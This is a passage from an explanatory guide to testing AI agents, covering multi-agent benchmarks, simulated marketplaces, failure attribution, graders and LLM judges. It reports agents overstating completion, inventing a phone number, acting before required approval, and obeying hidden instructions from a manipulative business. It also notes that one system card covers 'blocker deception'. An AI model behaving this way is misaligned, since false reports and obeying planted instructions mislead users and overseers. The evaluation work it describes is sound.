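Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one project-management task, an agent moved unfinished work to the next planning period and notified the people responsible, but it did not produce the report. It earned four of eight points, for a score of 25%.

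Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3% of the tasks with an average partial score of 39.3%. Some failures were social. A colleague told one agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. In another task, the agent couldn't find the person it needed in the chat program, so it gave a different user that person's name. Checking only the recipient's displayed name would have missed this error.

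Most models did poorly on tasks that needed the chat program. But those tasks also differ from the others in ways besides communication, and the benchmark has no version of them that gives the agent its colleagues' information in advance.

Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, made a comparison of this kind with 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. In the first version, the agent had all the tools. In the second, it had to send requests to one simulated colleague who had them. In the third, the tools were divided among six colleagues, who didn't announce which ones they had and wouldn't refer the agent to each other. Four OpenAI models averaged 83%, 74% and 45% success on the three versions, respectively.

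From the second version to the third, GPT-5.2's success fell by 63 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by only 11, which could be chance with so few tasks. The third version is harsher than most offices, where people usually refer a question to the right colleague. In 72 of the third version's 118 failures, the agent approached the right colleague but never obtained a fact it needed, and evaluators can't tell from the records whether the request was poor or the reply was wrong.

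### Colleagues with goals of their own

Colleagues in TheAgentCompany mostly supply information. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., November 2026), colleagues have authority and interests that can conflict with the agent's work. The agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations. Across 100 tasks, it deals with 482 colleagues and has to pass 566 checks, more than a quarter of which forbid an action.

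In one task, a national broadcast displaces a local television show in which an advertiser had bought time. The agent has to update the schedule and inform everyone, but it must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly in one of three runs. In the other two, it made the offer before it had that agreement, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer. A check of the final schedule would have missed the mistake, even though the advertiser had already read the offer.

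GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results, solving 84.0% of the tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50.0% in all three. Averaged over all models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. They also evaluated three of those four models, so the selection may favour the evaluated models that were not used to choose tasks.

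### Agents that buy and sell

A hotel's agent and a traveller's agent represent different interests, and both may negotiate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study such encounters. An assistant agent acts for each customer and a service agent for each business. The customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages and pay, and the business's agent can reply and propose an order. At the start, the customer's agent lacks information about which businesses can meet the request and at what price, and the business's agent lacks information about the customer's budget and preferences.

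The experiments used invented restaurants and building contractors, in markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The benefit to a customer, called utility, is

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price paid, $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and $V$ is the value of a suitable purchase, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the wanted items. Suppose those items cost $20 on average, so $V$ is $40. An agent that pays $18 at a suitable restaurant earns its customer $22. One that pays $15 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses the customer $15. Adding up the utilities of all customers gives consumer welfare.

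When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The commercial models did worse with ordinary keyword search, but still better than a buyer who picks the cheapest restaurant that has the right dishes and ignores amenities. Increasing the number of search results from three businesses to 100 reduced welfare further, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

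Agents also favoured the first offer they received. They accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases, and usually accepted the third in 7% or fewer. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, although GPT-4.1 showed a milder preference in the contractor market, where it accepted the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Accepting the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better. A company testing its travel-booking agent for this bias should therefore have a second hotel send a cheaper, equally suitable offer slightly later and measure how often the agent waits for it.

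Some businesses in the experiments tried to manipulate the customer's agent, such as with fake awards or hidden instructions. These tactics had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the manipulative business. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases.

Later tests have added other measures. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) scores the benefit to both buyer and seller in 160 negotiation tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 42.3 out of 100 to GPT-5.4's 35.6, but it did worse in markets with several buyers or sellers than in one-to-one deals. *BazaarBench* (October 2026) covers repeated sales between private individuals' agents. It checks the agents' claims against records of each item's owner, its condition and what the owner has already promised. Evaluators could test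 a hotel's agent the same way, by comparing the room it described with the room in the database.

### When the product is itself a team

A company may divide the trip between a planner, which chooses the flights and hotel, and a booking agent, which makes the reservations. The tester should first grade their joint result against the same conditions used for a single agent, because the traveller needs a valid trip however the company divides the work. The tester should also run one agent on the same tasks to find out whether the team is worth having.

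In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on τ²-bench. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that used the tools, and a policy adviser, all running on the same model. Across 13 valid model-domain combinations, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The average difference in the main analysis was 28 percentage points.

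Limits on how much text the team could generate explain part of this. In two combinations that Yang and Shi reran without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while generating 5.5 times as much text. The team also had a design fault, in that the orchestrator never saw the tool descriptions. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the changes the orchestrator ordered exactly as written. Because of this fault and the use of small models such as GPT-5 mini, the results are weak evidence about better-designed teams or stronger models. They do show why a tester should log every handover and compare what one agent ordered with what the next one did.

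### Finding which participant failed

Suppose the company's planner and booking agent also deal with the hotel's agent, and only half of the trips succeed. To find the weak point, the tester can replace one agent at a time with a known-good substitute and rerun the same tasks. The tester can replace the planner with a plan from the reference solution, the booking agent with a program that books exactly what the plan lists, or the hotel's agent with a program that reads rooms and prices from the database.

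The following numbers are invented. The planner does its part correctly in 80% of trials, the booking agent in 70% and the hotel's agent in 90%, and their errors are independent. The team then succeeds in $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 50.4\%$ of trials. A perfect replacement raises that participant's rate to 100%:

| Replaced with a known-good version | Trips that succeed (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 50.4% |
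| Planner | 63% |
| Booking agent | 72% |
| Hotel's agent | 56% |
| Planner and booking agent | 90% |
| Planner and hotel's agent | 70% |
| Booking agent and hotel's agent | 80% |
| All three | 100% |

Replacing the booking agent helps most, so the company should start with that agent. If the last row had been 85%, the remaining failures would suggest a problem with the task, the environment or the grader.

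The three single replacements gain 12.6, 21.6 and 5.6 points, a total of 39.8, while replacing everyone gains 49.6. The difference comes from trials with more than one fault, which still fail after a single repair. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for finding the cause of a failed run, uses *Shapley values* to handle such interactions. A participant's Shapley value is the gain from replacing it, averaged over every order in which the tester could replace the participants. Here the values are 16.2 points for the planner, 25.7 for the booking agent and 7.7 for the hotel's agent, which add up to 49.6.

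In real teams, errors are rarely independent. If the planner forgets to pass on the three-star minimum and the booking agent accepts a two-star room without checking the original request, either agent could have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such failures often have several plausible causes. The replacement planner must also use only what a good planner could have learned from the conversation. If it passes on a preference that nobody asked the traveller about, it gets credit for knowing the answer key.

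### Explaining a single failed trip

Success rates show where a team is weak, but not why a particular trip failed. Many evaluators ask a language model to read the transcript and identify the cause of the failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, but its judge only reasons about that correction and never carries it out. Such judgments are often wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), methods given the correct result found the right step in an average of 30.3% of cases from the logs alone, and in 33.3% when they could also rerun parts of the trial.

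Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about what caused a failure needs an actual intervention. In the trip example, the tester would restore the state just before the planner handed over its plan, substitute a good plan and let the other agents continue. The tester would also rerun the original plan several times from the same point, because a second attempt may succeed by chance.

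Restoring the state exactly is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in an environment where tools failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but at a 20% failure rate they diverged from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and when they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grades were the same even when the runs diverged, so checking only outcomes would not have caught the error. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, whose own randomness makes exact replay even harder.

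Some failures aren't caused by any of the company's own agents. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) describe a resort whose website lists a nightly rate but not the tax, so no agent can tell whether three nights fit the budget. They also visited 555 merchants' sites with automated clients that openly identified themselves. At 105 of the sites, including 43% of the 35 in travel, the clients couldn't even read the home page. A company can't fix a hotel's website or agent, but it can test whether its own agent notices the missing total and asks about it. It should therefore keep some trials with an unhelpful hotel even after it has found the cause of the failures.

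### When to use a script

Every participant that runs on a language model adds randomness to the test. If the simulated hotel's agent wrongly refuses a booking in 10% of trials, even a perfect booking agent can't score above 90%. Small differences also grow during a conversation, because a differently worded offer can lead the booking agent to ask a different question. The hotel's agent may therefore behave differently with two versions of the booking agent, so the tester needs more trials to tell them apart.

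A scripted participant behaves the same way every time. It suits a hotel whose correct replies follow from a table of rooms and prices, or an event that must occur in every trial, such as a bank declining the first card. Scripts also work well as known-good replacements. A scripted negotiator can still have private information that the agent doesn't see. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses the same rules for the other side with every agent and conceals that side's reservation price, the worst price it would accept. But a script can respond only to what its author foresaw. If the travel agent asks whether the hotel can store a bicycle, the script may have no answer, and the agent may fail for asking a reasonable question.

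A language model is the better choice when the test is about open conversation, persuasion or deception. The tester can still leave the important decisions to code. For example, a language model could read the travel agent's message and write the hotel's reply, while a program determines which rooms are free and rejects any price below $140 a night.

CoworkerBench divides the work in a similar way. Language models choose most of the colleagues' words, but software controls when a colleague can act, and 32% of the messages that colleagues start themselves have fixed wording. Every turn by the agent takes 30 simulated seconds, so a slow connection can't cause a missed deadline. If a scripted event does not happen as written, the software discards the run. With these controls, switching the model that played the colleagues did not significantly change any of three agents' scores on 30 tasks.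 By contrast, Yang and Shi used an ordinary simulated customer, and in the one combination where the team and the single agent had tied, the team scored 10 points higher when a different model played the customer.

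## Grading the result

When the agent stops, a grader uses the bookings and the conversation to decide whether it passed. Anthropic divides graders into code, language models and people. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject valid results that its author did not expect. Language models can grade open-ended results, but their grades vary and testers need to compare them with human grades. People set the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive.

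Within these groups, five graders are common. The table lists them from strictest to loosest:

| Grader | What it examines | Typical false pass | Typical false failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expected final state | The final database and a stored correct version | The agent paid without asking the traveller | A valid trip that differs from the stored one |
| Conditions on the final state | The final database and a list of requirements | A trip with a fault that no condition covers | A valid trip that a badly written condition excludes |
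| Event matching | A log of what the website registered | The agent took the right steps, then reversed one | The agent got the right result without triggering a listed event |
| LLM judge | Messages, screenshots and other records of the trial | A convincing trial with one wrong detail | An unusual but valid route |
| Person | The same records, or their own conversation with the agent | The person believes a false closing message | The agent correctly refused, and the customer is disappointed |

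### Checking the final state

Comparing the result with a single expected state suits tasks with only one correct result. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a data-cleaning task. A program applies the agent's changes to the original table, and every cell must match the expected table. For a travel task, the benchmark instead accepts any trip within the budget, as long as the database contains exactly one valid outbound ticket, one valid return ticket and one suitable hotel stay.

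The grading program has to check where the user would look for the result. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants on computers with working calendar, email, reminder and notes apps. In one trial, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good briefing about a company's competitors, but it saved the calendar entries and notes as ordinary files instead of adding them to the apps. A grader that read only the text might have passed this work, even though the user's calendar was still empty.

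Liang and colleagues also ran the same 40 tasks in a version where the agent only described the changes it would make. The average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59.7 to 64.6 for Qwen3.5-Plus, and they conclude that grading text overstates how well agents do. The evidence is weaker than it appears from those averages, because much of the difference came from seven of the 80 comparisons. Scores in those seven differed by 77 points on average, which they attributed to failures in execution. Each agent apparently ran each version once, so some of those failures may be chance. In 13 other comparisons, they attributed the difference to the gap between described and real changes. Those differences averaged 14 points, which adds only $13 \times 14/80 \approx 2.3$ points to the overall average difference.

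### The checks for the trip to Pittsburgh

CRAB-Bench has two sets of checks, both in code. One set examines the database. The other compares the bookings with what the agent told the traveller. For the Chicago to Pittsburgh trip, they could look like this:

```
# Checks on the database
trip     = active bookings that did not exist at the start
outbound = flights in trip from Chicago to Pittsburgh
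return   = flights in trip from Pittsburgh to Chicago
hotel    = hotel stays in trip

require exactly one outbound, one return and one hotel
require nothing else in trip
require outbound and return leave in the morning
require outbound leaves between June 20 and June 25
require hotel is in Pittsburgh and has at least 3 stars
require hotel check-in = outbound arrival date
require hotel check-out = return date = check-in + 3 days
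require total price of trip <= 1200
require amount charged = total price of trip
require no other customer's records changed

# Checks on the conversation
for each item in trip:
    require agent identified it to the traveller before booking
    require traveller approved it
for each price or total that the agent stated:
    require it matches the database
if agent booked only part of the trip:
    require agent offered a transfer to a person

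pass only if every requirement holds
```

Wang and colleagues do not describe a check for duplicate bookings, so the requirement of exactly one booking of each kind comes from AGIBenchmark.

Suppose the flights cost $250 each and the hotel costs $300 for the three nights, for a total of $800. Three trials could end as follows:

| Ending | Database checks | Conversation checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
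| The agent books the trip and reports a total of $800 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent books the same trip but reports a total of $700 | Pass | Fail, because the stated total is wrong | Fail |
| The agent books the same hotel room twice and correctly reports a total of $1,100 | Fail, because there are two hotel bookings | Pass | Fail |

The program has to count reservations to detect the double booking. The total is still below $1,200, and a program that only looked for a suitable hotel would pass the trial.

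In CRAB-Bench, the checks that compare the agent's words with its bookings failed 280 times. In 56% of these failures, the agent booked a hotel or attraction without first telling the traveller its name. In 16%, the total in the agent's summary differed from the charge, and in 12%, the agent booked something other than the plan the traveller had approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to disclose the name in 84 cases, which may explain why it did worse on the conversation checks than on the bookings. Some travellers would not mind learning the hotel's name afterwards, as long as the hotel met their requirements. A company that adopts these checks should decide whether that omission is as serious as a wrong price.

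The conversation checks also miss some errors. Most of the checks apply only if the agent mentions the relevant item, so an agent that gives no closing summary can't fail the check on the summary. CRAB-Bench checks prices, names, booking numbers and the approved plan, but not dates or departure times, so an agent could book the right return flight and tell the traveller that it leaves a day later. A tester can add a check for this, but a program may have trouble extracting dates and prices from ordinary language, such as "just under eight hundred for everything".

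### Matching recorded events

Emelyanov and colleagues grade the tasks in WebPageBench from a log that the mock websites write during the trial. When the agent selects a city or adds a ticket to the basket, the page records an event with its details. The task of buying an economy rail ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg has seven conditions: the departure city, the arrival city, the date, the train, the fare, the addition to the basket and a successful payment. An agent that chooses the wrong fare but meets the other six conditions scores zero.

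For most conditions, one matching event anywhere in the log is enough. For quantities, only the last event counts, so an agent that adds two tickets and then a third fails a condition that requires two. But an agent that selects the economy fare, switches to a more expensive one and pays might still meet a condition that requires the economy fare, because the log contains the earlier selection. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can't distinguish between different orders of the same events, and they have not tested it against deliberate attempts to fool it.

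The method can also mark a correct result as a failure. If a site accepts a web address with the cities already filled in, an agent could use it to reach the right train without selecting either city, and the log would lack two required events.

The logs show that an agent's own signal that it has finished can be very unreliable. GPT-5.6 Luna in the OpenManus harness declared all 152 tasks finished but met the conditions in only 59% of them. In the OpenHands harness, the same model declared 64% finished and passed 63%. Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenHands declared only 46% finished but passed 57%. The size and direction of the error depended on the harness, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

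### A language model as the judge

ClawBench runs on live websites, where the tester can't inspect the database, so its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, works from records. It receives the task, records of a person completing it and of the agent's trial, and the blocked final request, if there was one. The records include video, screenshots, web traffic, messages, clicks and keystrokes. The judge returns a pass or a fail with reasons, and the agent can pass by a different route from the person's.

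A judge can notice problems that a simple program misses. In the trial where Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned a skincare order at the address step, the checkout page had already sent a request that matched the stored pattern for an order, even though the address, city and phone number were still empty. A program that checked only for that request would have passed the trial. The judge failed it because the agent had not submitted the order. A program that rejected empty fields would also have failed the trial, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem.

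Judges also pass trials they should fail. In a task on the Make-A-Wish charity's website, the agent invented a phone number. The judge mentioned the invented number in its explanation and passed the trial anyway.

To improve the judge, Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on a set of trials, edited its instructions to resolve each disagreement, and retested it on the whole set. A tester who does this should measure the judge's accuracy on trials outside that set, because the judge will do well on the cases its instructions were edited to fix.

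### How often the judge agreed with a person

Zhang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trials and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. With 153 trials per model, the published percentages determine how many verdicts of each kind there were:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6's trials | GPT-5.4's trials |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate according to the judge | 33.3% | 6.5% |
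| Success rate according to the person | 34.6% | 8.5% |
| Both passed the trial | 47 | 0 |
| Only the judge passed it | 4 | 10 |
| Only the person passed it | 6 | 13 |
| Both failed it | 96 | 130 |

For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 trials and the person passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they had no passes in common. Yet their success rates were only two percentage points apart. A program that marked every trial as a failure would have agreed with the person 91.5% of the time, more often than the judge did. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of a judge when most trials fail, and a tester should report false passes and false failures separately.

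The judge was the same model as one of the agents, and it was more accurate on that agent's trials. It doesn't seem to have favoured them, because it passed two fewer than the human grader did. GPT-5.4's trials may have been harder to judge for another reason, such as its tendency to stop after a few steps. The human grader may also have made some of the errors. To find out, a second person would need to grade the same trials independently.

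### How judge errors change a low score

Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $f$ the share of failed trials that the judge passes, and $m$ the share of successful trials that it fails. The measured success rate is then

$$\text{measured rate} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

If the person's verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 are correct, the judge wrongly passed 4 of the 100 failures and wrongly failed 6 of the 53 successes, so $f = 4\%$ and $m = 11.3\%$. With these error rates, agents of different abilities would get these scores:

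| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7% | 69% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 29% |
| 35% | 33.6% | 8% |
| 70% | 63.3% | 2% |

For the agent that succeeds 2% of the time, the judge's score is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the passes are false. This agent fails far more often than it succeeds, so even a small error rate on failures adds many false passes. For the agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the score is too low, because there are many successes for the judge to wrongly mark as failures. This judge overstates success when the true rate is below about 26% and understates it above that.

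The errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. Each additional point of true success raises the measured rate by only $1 - m - f = 0.85$ points, so a real improvement of ten points is measured as 8.5 points.

If a tester knows the error rates, they can solve the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

This correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, and in ClawBench they appear to differ. On GPT-5.4's trials, the judge passed 10 of 140 failures and missed all 13 successes. Correcting GPT-5.4's measured success rate of 6.5% with the judge's error rates on Claude Sonnet 4.6's trials gives 3.0%, which is further from the human grader's 8.5% than the uncorrected rate.

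When an agent rarely succeeds, it makes more sense to have a person read every trial that the judge passed. For GPT-5.4, that would have been ten trials. The person should also read a sample of the trials that the judge failed, to find successes it missed.

### Using a judge only when code cannot run

STAGE-Claw, published in June 2026, gives each task a program that checks the files, calendar entries, reminders and other changes the agent was supposed to make. A language model grades the trial only if that program crashes, runs out of time or can't read part of the saved state because of a fault in the test's own tools. Liang and colleagues report that their programs could check all 40 tasks in the final set without the language model.

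This arrangement limits the judge's errors to a few trials and saves money, but a crash can change the standard an agent has to meet. Suppose the agent for the Pittsburgh trip saves an itinerary in a broken format, and the checking program crashes when it tries to open the file. The broken file is the agent's fault, but a lenient judge might read the text and pass it. The tester should record which grader decided each trial and find out why the program failed. If the test's own tools caused the crash, it is better to repair them and rerun the program on the saved state than to rely on the judge.

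A judge is useful even when the code works, because some conditions, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, are hard to express as conditions on a database. The tester can use code to check the bookings and have the judge grade only the explanation.

People are the least constrained graders because they can take anything into account, including things they shouldn't. The comparison with τ-bench's automatic score showed that customers' judgments of whether a task succeeded can differ from what the database shows. Reviewers who grade trials should see the database and the policy as well as the conversation, so that they don't base their grade on a confident closing message.

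### What the final state can hide

Even a perfect check of the final database can pass a bad trial. The agent may have broken a rule, such as taking payment without the confirmation that the policy requires. It may have caused harm before correcting a mistake, for example by charging the wrong card and refunding the money after the traveller's rent payment had bounced. Or it may have booked the first hotel in the list without looking at its rating, and the hotel happened to be a correct choice.

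AGIBenchmark separates these cases by giving each trial up to three verdicts, on whether the agent reached the goal, whether it took a forbidden action, and whether it provided the required evidence. For example, an agent may not hold two tickets for the same part of a journey at any time, even if it later cancels one. In one travel task, the evidence is an itinerary that the agent sends, which must match the bookings. All three verdicts applied to 930 trials, and the agent reached the goal in 276 of them. It took a forbidden action in three of those 276 and lacked the required evidence in eight, so grading only the final state would have wrongly passed 11 of the 276 (4%).

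The audits of τ-bench found violations in a much larger share of passing trials than AGIBenchmark did. AGIBenchmark's programs check a few specific rules per task, while the audits used language models to compare transcripts with a whole policy. The agents and tasks also differed. How often testers find violations in trials with a correct final state depends largely on how many rules they check.

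An agent can also omit something important from its report, such as an obstacle that blocked part of its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

The conversation checks for the Pittsburgh trip would miss such an omission because they compare only what the agent said with the database. To test for it, the tester could deliberately make the tool that shows a hotel's cancellation terms return an error in every trial. The traveller asks for a hotel with free cancellation, and the agent passes only if it tells her that it could not verify the terms. A program can cause the error reliably, but an LLM judge or a person would probably have to read the agent's message.

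### When a reply does not show whether the booking worked

A hotel booking tool may reply "processing" and never confirm the result. If the agent tries again, it may book the traveller a second room, but if it moves on, she may have none. A careful agent therefore checks her bookings before deciding whether to retry.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks in which the agent has to take an action that changes something, such as booking a train or issuing a refund. The first attempt at this action always returned an unclear reply. Each task had two versions, one in which the action had taken effect and one in which it had not. The reply was the same in both, so the agent could find out which had happened only by checking. Each model attempted each version once, for 180 trials per version.

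The agents reached the goal in 67 of 180 trials when the action had taken effect, but in only 14 of 180 when it had not. With normal replies, they reached it in 70 of 180.

An agent could fail before it ever received the unclear reply, so Zhu and colleagues later examined the 310 trials in which the reply appeared:

| What the agent did next | Trials |
|---|---|
| Checked the state before any second attempt | 63 |
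| Made a second attempt before any check | 12 |
| Neither successfully checked nor tried again | 235 |

The last group shows how luck can affect a score. In this group, 52 of 119 trials reached the goal when the action had taken effect, and none of 116 did when it had not. A tester who ran only the version in which the action took effect would have counted those 52 trials as successes, though none of the agents had made sure that the action worked.

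Duplicates were less common. The agent broke a rule of any kind in 17 of the 157 trials where the action had taken effect and the agent saw the unclear reply, so at most 11% of those trials involved a forbidden duplicate.

The strongest models tested were affected too. Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with normal replies. With unclear replies, they completed 11 and 12 of 24 trials respectively, about the same as an agent that always assumes success would. The results do not cover the leading commercial models, which may check more often. The group of 235 includes agents that tried to check or retry but were rejected by the tool, so not all of them ignored the problem.

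For the trip, the tester can copy this design by creating two versions of the task. The hotel tool replies "processing" in both, but only the first has a booking in the database. The agent should pass both versions. Requiring exactly one hotel booking catches a duplicate in the first and a missing booking in the second.

### Should the path affect the score?

Testers disagree about whether a grader should consider only the result or also how the agent reached it.

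The strongest reason to grade only the result is that test designers can't foresee every good route, which is also an argument against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. Zhu and colleagues therefore use their reference solutions only to show that a task is possible, and never score an agent by how closely it followed them. Scoring the path can also reward agents that achieve nothing. In AGIBenchmark, with normal replies, the small model Nemotron 3 Nano broke none of the process rules but completed none of the tasks. The rules mostly forbid actions, so an agent that does very little has few chances to break them.

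The argument for grading the path is that the final state omits some of what customers and companies care about. Emelyanov and colleagues object that checks of the final state can't distinguish the steps an agent took from the state it left behind. Liang and colleagues add that a result alone doesn't show where the work went wrong. A calendar entry at the wrong hour might come from a time zone mistake or from trusting an outdated email, and these need different fixes. A third reason, from AGIBenchmark's unclear replies, is that an agent that passes by luck today may fail in the same situation tomorrow.

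Recording an agent's steps helps evaluators find faults, but the need to find faults doesn't justify failing a trial that produced the right result. A step should affect the verdict only if the company or the customer would object to its absence even when everything turned out well. For example, Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires it to verify the customer's identity, which a company would want even if the person asking turned out to be the real customer. By contrast, a traveller wouldn't care whether an agent searched for flights or hotels first.

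Testers can often avoid the dispute by making a step visible in the result. CRAB-Bench gives its simulated traveller a tool that records her approval of a payment. A grader could check that this record exists and predates the charge, which would verify her consent without an LLM judge. To find out whether the agent reads hotel ratings, the tester can put a two-star hotel called the Grand Palace at the top of the list. An agent that doesn't read the ratings will probably book it and fail on the result.

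Checking some rules still requires examining the steps the agent took. For example, to catch an agent that opens another traveller's itinerary, the tester needs a log of every record the agent read and a check that fails the trial if the log contains someone else's record.

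## Finding errors in the test itself

Suppose a company's agent fails 40 of 100 trips. Some of those failures may be the fault of the test. The hotel may have no room free for the third night, or the grader may insist on an airline that the traveller never mentioned. Some of the 60 passes may be wrong too. The company can find many of these errors before it relies on the score:

1. Run the reference solution through the same tools and graders that the agent will face. If it fails, the task is broken.
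2. Run an agent that does nothing. If it passes, the grader is too lenient.
3. Run several agents, some much stronger than others. List the tasks that none of them passes and the tasks that stronger agents fail more often than weaker ones.
4. Read the transcripts for the listed tasks, along with a sample of ordinary passes and failures.
5. Ask two people who know the policy to decide independently whether the agent or the test was at fault.
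6. Repair or remove each faulty task and give the test a new version number.
7. Run every agent again on the new version, along with the reference solution and the agent that does nothing, because a repair can introduce a new error.

### What an agent that does nothing can pass

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, more than the 35% that GPT-4o passed in 2024. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that in 19 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids. The expected result in those tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes. GPT-4o must have failed some of them, presumably by making a change it should have refused. Only 6% of the retail tasks are of this kind.

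A good test needs tasks where the agent should refuse, but these tasks make a single overall score hard to interpret. An agent that scores 60% may have passed all the airline tasks that need no change and only 35% of the tasks that require one. The tester can report the two groups separately. The tester can also require the agent to explain its refusal, then rerun the agent that does nothing to confirm that it now fails.

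The paper's main product is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues compiled from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. It has three parts:

- *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to measure. The checks include clearing away leftovers from earlier tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and providing a program that solves each task automatically.
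- *Outcome validity* means that the grader's verdict shows whether the agent really succeeded. For a state check, the expected results must include every state that a successful agent could produce, and the grader must also look at parts of the database that should not have changed.
- Reporting covers what the benchmark's builders publish, such as known faults, statistical uncertainty and the score of a trivial agent.

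Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

One of the ten was OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs. Changes to websites since its release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. The paper reports that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. But 13 of 46 is 28%, so the loss is that large only if the agent would have passed all 13 tasks had they worked.

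### Tasks that nobody passes

The command-line test Terminal-Bench provides good evidence that unsolved tasks deserve a close look. In May 2026, its maintainers changed 28 tasks and ran several agents on them again. According to the version 2.1 release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026), agents then passed several tasks that none had passed before, leaving none unsolved. The largest gains came on tasks that agents had failed because outside software had changed, the computer's resources didn't match the task's needs, or the instructions were wrong. User reports prompted many of the fixes.

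An unsolved task can also just be hard, as many of the 68 unsolved tasks on ClawBench's live websites probably are. The tester has to read the transcripts to tell whether the task is hard or the test has an error.

If stronger agents fail a task more often than weaker ones, the grader may be marking correct behaviour as failure. Anthropic describes such a case in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Several tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that stopped at the target, as instructed, scored lower than models that ignored it. A travel test would have the same flaw if it told the agent it could spend up to $1,200 and then rejected a trip that cost exactly $1,200.

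A task that every agent passes can also be a sign of an error in the test. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues were revising the cybersecurity test CVE-Bench, they noticed that agents consistently passed one kind of task. They found a fault in the test's setup, and success rates fell by 10% after they fixed it.

### The audit of τ-bench's airline tasks

In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published an audit of the 50 original airline tasks. They had transcripts from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all running in the same simple agent harness.

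They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. They used these tasks to write instructions for two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed trial, a judge received the transcript, the policy and the expected answer. The judge flagged the task if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably done what the customer asked, and if a fault in the task best explained the failure. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

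They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected result conflicts with the policy | 9 | The agent is supposed to cancel a booking that meets none of the policy's conditions for cancellation |
| The simulated user's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | A tool that should move the customer to another cabin changes only the price |

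Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' average pass^5, the probability that an agent passes a task in all five trials, from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the remaining 25.

These two averages also imply that agents had a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks. A rate of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks passed every time, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10, which leaves 0.4 of a task for the faulty half. The score nearly doubled because the team removed that half, and agents had almost never passed those tasks consistently.

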